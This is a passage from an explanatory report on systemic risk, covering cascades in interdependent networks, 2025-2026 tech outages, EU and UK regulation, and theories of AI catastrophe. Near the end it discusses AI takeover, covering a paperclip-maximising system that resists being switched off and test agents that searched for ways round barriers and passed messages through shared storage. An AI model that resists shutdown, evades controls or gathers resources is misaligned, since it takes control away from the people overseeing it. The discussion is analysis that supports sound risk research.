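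The squared factor explains the jump. When *P* is small, 1 − *e*<sup>−*kP*</sup> is close to *kP*. The first equation then becomes roughly *P* = *pkP*, so an arbitrarily small core is possible just above *p* = 1/*k*. In the second equation, the right-hand side is close to *pk*<sup>2</sup>*P*<sup>2</sup>, which is far smaller than *P* when *P* is tiny. A very small core therefore cannot sustain itself, so as *p* falls, the core vanishes while it is still large. Buldyrev and colleagues put the critical value of *p* at 2.4554/*k*, or about 0.614 when *k* is 4.

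With more interdependent networks, a smaller loss causes collapse. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) show in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* that the exponent 2 becomes *n* for *n* networks. With four links per node, their formula implies that three networks collapse after a loss of about 23%, four collapse after a loss of about 12%, and six would have no common core even before any loss.

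*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates its model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. The simulation uses a map of the Italian power grid and connects each control server to the nearest power station. The loss of one station switches off four servers and cuts off three more, and failures then spread back and forth between stations and servers until more than half the system is down. The simulation assumes that no server has backup power and that a station cannot run without its server, so the real blackout may have spread differently.

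Havlin and colleagues report that relaxing that assumption can make the decline gradual again. This happens when only 10% of the nodes in each network depend on the other network, while at 80% the collapse is still abrupt. A hospital generator or a recovery key on paper protects one node, but enough of them can therefore make the whole system fail gradually instead of abruptly.

The model fits the cloud outages only loosely. It destroys nodes at random and treats them all alike, whereas the AWS outage began with a single directory entry on which a whole region relied. It also leaves out repair, and slow repair was a large part of the problem. The model is relevant mainly because it shows the danger of mutual dependence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, suggest that AI could create more of it. If AI systems controlled the water supply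 that cools the data centres they ran in, a fault in either could stop both. They do not estimate how likely this is.

### When connections help

Connections between networks can also prevent failures. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) use a model in which each node can carry a limited load. Load arrives at random, and an overloaded node passes its entire load to its neighbours, which may then overload too. They ran the model on two American power grids, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them, and on simpler artificial networks.

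As the share of nodes in the artificial networks with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a large cascade in a given network fell by 70%, because its neighbour could absorb the excess load. With too many links, the risk rose again because each network also received more of the other's overloads. But even a moderate number of links made the largest cascades across the two networks larger.

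This is compatible with Buldyrev and colleagues' result because links mean different things in the two models. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link between the networks is a dependency, so losing one end always harms the other. In Brummitt and colleagues' model, it is an outlet for excess load. Cloud services have both kinds of link. A customer who can move work to another region has an outlet if that region has room. AWS's health checks removed so much equipment that some customers' remaining servers could not carry the load. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one of these systems can remove.

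### November 2026

Seven large American companies and agencies had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports what each said about the cause.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft began to install in the summer |
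| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights could not take off for over four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures were late | A system outage, with no further detail |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare failed for a time | An internal update |
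| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information went down | The outage happened during routine maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft, United, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott also said there was no evidence of either. (A person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that somebody had also broken into an unclassified CIA system, but that attack is not one of the seven outages.) These statements come from the organisations whose systems failed, and some explain very little. Still, the failures involved different systems, and nobody has produced evidence of a common cause.

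Whether seven outages in seven days could plausibly be a coincidence depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they are independent and average two a week, seven or more will occur in about one week in 220, so the chance of such a week in any given year is roughly one in five. If they average only one a week, the yearly chance is below half a percent. The normal rate is hard to establish because news coverage is uneven. Trouble signing in to a hotel website, for example, would probably have attracted little attention in a quieter week.

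Organisations that share no equipment can also fail in the same week if something makes them all change their software at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations each make two changes a week, and one change in a thousand causes a serious outage. Together they will average two serious outages a week. If an urgent warning leads each organisation to make five changes in one week, the average rises to five, and the chance of seven or more is about 24%. The outages would still be independent of each other once the warning had gone out.

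### Flaws that AI finds

On 17 November, American authorities issued an urgent notice about a flaw in Java that the security company Calif said it had found with AI's help. The month before, the authorities had urgently warned everyone to install patches for serious flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patches, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. His account is the clearest link between AI and any of the seven outages, but the link is indirect, because AI's part was to help find the flaws that people then hurried to patch.

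There is less evidence about the other six outages. Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents caused its outage. It began installing the faulty fix in the summer, before the PHP warning, and did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an update but did not say whether it concerned security. The evidence therefore supports AI-driven patching as a cause of one major outage and, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, of some limited outages and delays elsewhere, but it does not support blaming AI for the week's outages as a whole.

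The pressure to patch quickly is likely to last. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it corrects. Once a patch is public, everyone who has not installed it becomes an easier target. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had faced the same pressure, sending new files quickly to their whole networks because attackers keep changing their methods. After the CrowdStrike outage, John Pescatore wrote in SANS's *NewsBites* that having to slow down security updates "is like widening the bullseye for attackers".

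Releasing updates in stages is a reasonable compromise only for faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost at once, so even a short first stage would probably have exposed the problem. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months after the company began to install it, and no security team could delay every patch that long.

### Are large providers still safer?

The case for relying on a few large providers is that they fail less often than most firms' own equipment would. AWS's outage in October 2025 lasted about 14.5 hours, or 0.17% of a year. To match that bad year, a firm running its own servers would have to keep its total downtime, including from broken disks, power cuts and botched updates, below an average of 17 minutes a week. Cloudflare's worst outage in six years lasted less than 0.07% of a year.

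These figures are only a rough guide. They leave out smaller failures in the same year, and they overstate what many customers lost, since virtual servers already running at AWS were unaffected. AWS's *Post-Event Summaries* lists the failures that AWS considers broad and significant by its own criteria. Few firms publish comparable records for their own servers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

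A shared provider may do more harm overall even if it is much more reliable, because failures can do more harm when they happen together. Suppose each of 100 firms would lose 20 hours a year on its own servers, at different times, but only five hours with a shared provider, all at once. Sharing cuts the total from 2,000 firm-hours to 500, so it is the better choice unless each hour lost does more than four times as much harm when all the firms stop together. It probably does not for music services, since listeners can wait, but it might for hospitals. Tully and colleagues counted disrupted services, not injuries, so we cannot use their study to estimate how much more harm simultaneous outages do in medicine.

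Customers can also reduce their own exposure. InfoQ (2025) reported that after the AWS outage, engineers debated whether to spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud altogether. Using several regions would have helped many customers during that outage, though not the Redshift users whose permissions depended on Virginia. It would not have helped against CrowdStrike's update, which went to customers everywhere. A hospital that wants protection from that kind of failure needs some computers with different security software, and staff who know how to run both products.

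## Systemic risk in AI law and in accounts of AI catastrophe, from 2018

A hospital can buy different security software for some of its computers, but it cannot control how many other hospitals rely on the same supplier. In the 2020s the European Union and the United Kingdom gave regulators new powers over large platforms, AI developers and the technology companies that banks depend on. Researchers disagreed about which kind of AI failure to fear most.

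### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2018 most writers on AI risk sorted the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using a working system to do harm, for instance by forging a video of a politician. In an accident, the system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misjudges the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that a technology can also do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. They called this a structural perspective on risk.

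Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed account, interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilise their armies either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as planned, yet they may have helped turn a crisis into a world war. AI might put similar pressure on nuclear powers if it made hidden missiles easier to find. A government that feared losing its weapons might strike first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

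Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. After an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared an overcautious car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

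Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off. Suppose 20 skiers cross a slope and each has a 10% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is 88%, and keeping one skier at home lowers it only to 86%. On a gentler slope, where each skier's chance is 1%, the risk with all 20 crossing is 18%.

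The three labels overlap, as the Uber case shows. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers must have known that the car would be less safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worries more about the word "structural". In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah points out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. The warning is fair, since the engineers at Uber chose to switch off the brake, even though they were under pressure.

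### Systemic risk in two European laws

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Their owners must assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term that the Act does not define. Instead it lists four kinds of harm:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
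- damage to public debate, elections or public security
- harm to public health, children or people's well-being, including gender-based violence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" found in the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

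Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each fragment of text. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments, needs about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and falls below the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same text, needs 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and exceeds it. The calculation does not include how widely a model is used, so the smaller model would fall below the threshold even if a thousand banks used it. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model if it judges that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it may consider the number of users.

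Developers of designated models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, as *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports.

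An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the definition of systemic risk or the training threshold. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the amendment's 11 changes, including new enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. So a hiring model that many employers share may be too small for the systemic-risk rules to cover, and the high-risk rules will not apply to it until December 2027.

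For the most advanced models, a voluntary code of practice names four main dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Following the code is a practical way to comply, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that only official standards can create that presumption, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

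The Hugging Face break-in happened just before the new powers began. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### What a model can do and who depends on it

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act is wrong to base its definition of systemic risk on the abilities of a single model, since research on finance looks at how institutions affect one another. They propose four criteria instead: how much of a system the harm reaches, whether it damages something collective beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. A chatbot that gets one person's birthday wrong meets none of these criteria, but all four may apply if chatbots produce so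 many plausible falsehoods that people stop trusting news and evidence in court.

They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise.

| Level | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Many organisations rely on it | A biased model distorts hiring and lending at once |
| Several models | Similar data or design makes them fail together | Trading models all react to stress in the same way |
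| Model and platform | The platform spreads what the model produces | Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on X |
| Model and institution | An institution builds its decisions around the model | Predictive policing directs officers by biased records |

The AI Act's definition fits these levels poorly because it requires the risk to be "specific" to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that this probably means a risk markedly greater in those models than in others. Invented facts might then not count, because newer models generally invent fewer. Yet a model that answers a billion questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong still gives ten million wrong answers a day. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way to include this risk, by arguing that the newest models' mistakes are more convincing.

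Because the wording refers to the most advanced models, an older one may also stop qualifying when better models appear, even if just as many organisations depend on it. The wording also requires an effect on the EU market, which is an awkward test for damage to democracy or the environment. Hacker and colleagues would drop both restrictions. They also criticise the code of practice for leaving fundamental rights off its main list, although Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) includes risks to such rights among those that developers must address.

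They think the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better, but other scholars have criticised its open list for leaving the term's meaning to negotiation between regulators and platforms. The four criteria have a similar weakness because they have no thresholds. Hacker and colleagues apply them to large-scale discrimination, invented facts and environmental damage, and find that all three qualify as systemic risks. It is hard to tell from these cases which widespread harms would not qualify.

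There is also a good case for regulating by capability. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the heaviest duties to certain models to spare small companies, draw a clear line, or concentrate enforcement where danger is most likely. They object only to a definition that implies other models cannot cause systemic risk. Developers can also estimate the amount of training before release, when nobody yet depends on the model.

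Recent failures support both approaches. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a company's own test, so a rule based on the number of customers could have missed them. In Cloudflare's 2025 outage, a faulty file for a bot-detection model stopped websites around the world. A capability threshold would not have covered that model, which was dangerous because of its position in the network.

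### Suppliers that banks cannot easily replace

Financial regulators start with how much the financial system depends on a supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they designate a technology supplier as critical based on how its failure would affect financial services, which institutions rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing AI models.

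Regulators can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. Such an order may be hard to carry out, because a supplier becomes critical partly by being difficult to replace.

British rules are similar. In July 2026 the Treasury named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", with oversight from 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures.

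On 17 November the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, best known as an investment manager, also sells software that other investors use to manage their holdings. The regulators have not yet decided how to recover the cost of overseeing these companies, and the deadline for comments is 19 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

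It is too early to tell whether either set of rules prevents outages. Even if oversight makes a shared supplier more reliable, a failure there will still stop all the banks that depend on it at once.

Financial authorities have also worried about AI itself. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data on how much firms depended on a few suppliers. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests designed for AI.

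Lists of critical suppliers address only part of this risk. Firms with different suppliers can still drive prices down together if they follow similar selling rules, as in Kohli's simulation. Stress tests that cover many firms at once are better suited to finding that problem.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The largest risks in the debate are existential, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause such a catastrophe.

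A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event. In the best-known thought experiment, people tell a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than they are, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over more and more resources and prevents anyone from switching it off, because both steps lead to more paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

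Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Forged media have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to attack, and mass surveillance has weakened trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars as governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response.

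Damage accumulates when it occurs faster than people can repair it. Suppose a society has at most 100 units of reserve, such as savings, trained staff and public trust. If disruptions use up 10 units a month and people can rebuild 12, the reserve stays close to full. If disruptions grow to 15 units a month, the reserve shrinks by 3 units a month, reaching 40 after 20 months. A shock of 50 units, which the society could have absorbed at the start, would then exhaust the reserve.

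A long list of harms therefore does not support the hypothesis unless repair is also falling behind. The evidence on that is mixed. After the large outages of 2024 and 2025, most services returned within hours or days, and aviation became much safer over decades because people kept learning from crashes. But organisations now have to patch AI-discovered flaws so quickly that the patches have caused at least one major outage.

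Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or ruining its future, and replies that today's world is much more connected. COVID-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Connectedness explains how a collapse might become global, but not why it would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard by requiring an argument for extinction to explain both why people could not stop the damage and why no surviving group could adapt or rebuild. Evidence that one step in the argument is likely does not establish the others.

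Another objection is that gradual damage across many sectors is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor the damage, and proposes a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. The proposal is sensible, but nobody yet knows what to measure to tell whether a whole society is near a threshold. For decisive catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the international system for limiting nuclear weapons.

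### Would a takeover be a breakdown?

Theories of normal accidents and systemic risk mostly describe systems that stop working. People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, can object that an AI takeover would be different because the system would be taking control to achieve a goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts misalignment in a separate category from systemic risks, which no single actor intends.

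A chain of bank failures stops when it reaches a bank with enough capital to absorb the losses. One strong defence may not stop an AI system that plans, because the system can search for a weaker one, as the agents in OpenAI's test searched for ways round the barriers they met.

A takeover need not involve an outage either. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future, perhaps while people go on living in material comfort. Hospitals, banks and power stations might then all work better than they do now, and someone who measured systemic risk by counting failures would conclude that it had fallen.

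Even so, accident research can help to explain why safeguards fail. An AI system could take control only if it had access to computers, money or weapons and people failed to stop it. They might fail for ordinary reasons, such as the shared software store at OpenAI that let supposedly separate agents exchange messages. Accident research does little to explain why training would produce a system that pursues control.

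People might also lose control without any AI system planning to take it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes competent, well-meaning people who hand over more and more decisions to AI because their company or country would otherwise fall behind. This resembles the railways of 1914 more than the paperclip story, because stopping any one company would leave the others under the same pressure.

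### Resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policy should focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because people and institutions had to adapt. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major risks. Because experts disagree widely about it, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would be useful regardless of who is right.

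Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the best defences to lie outside the AI model. A model cannot distinguish a shop's request for a persuasive e-mail from a fraudster's, but an e-mail filter can check the message for signs of fraud, whoever or whatever wrote it. They also oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies, the sort of control that Kasirzadeh recommends to guard against decisive catastrophes. If everyone had to build on the same few models, one flaw could affect everyone.

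This argument is strong for harms from which people can recover. It is weaker for a permanent takeover, because there would be no recovery to prepare for. It also depends on time, since hospitals, banks and governments may not become resilient soon enough if AI improves faster than they can adapt.

Some precautions are useful on either view. Giving each AI agent only the access it needs limits both the damage from an ordinary fault and what a misaligned system could control. Hospital staff who can work without AI also help in both cases. But the two aims conflict over how many companies should develop the most powerful models. With more developers, a shared flaw would be less likely to stop everything, but more companies could lose control of a dangerous system. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 2% with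 two developers and nearly 10% with ten.
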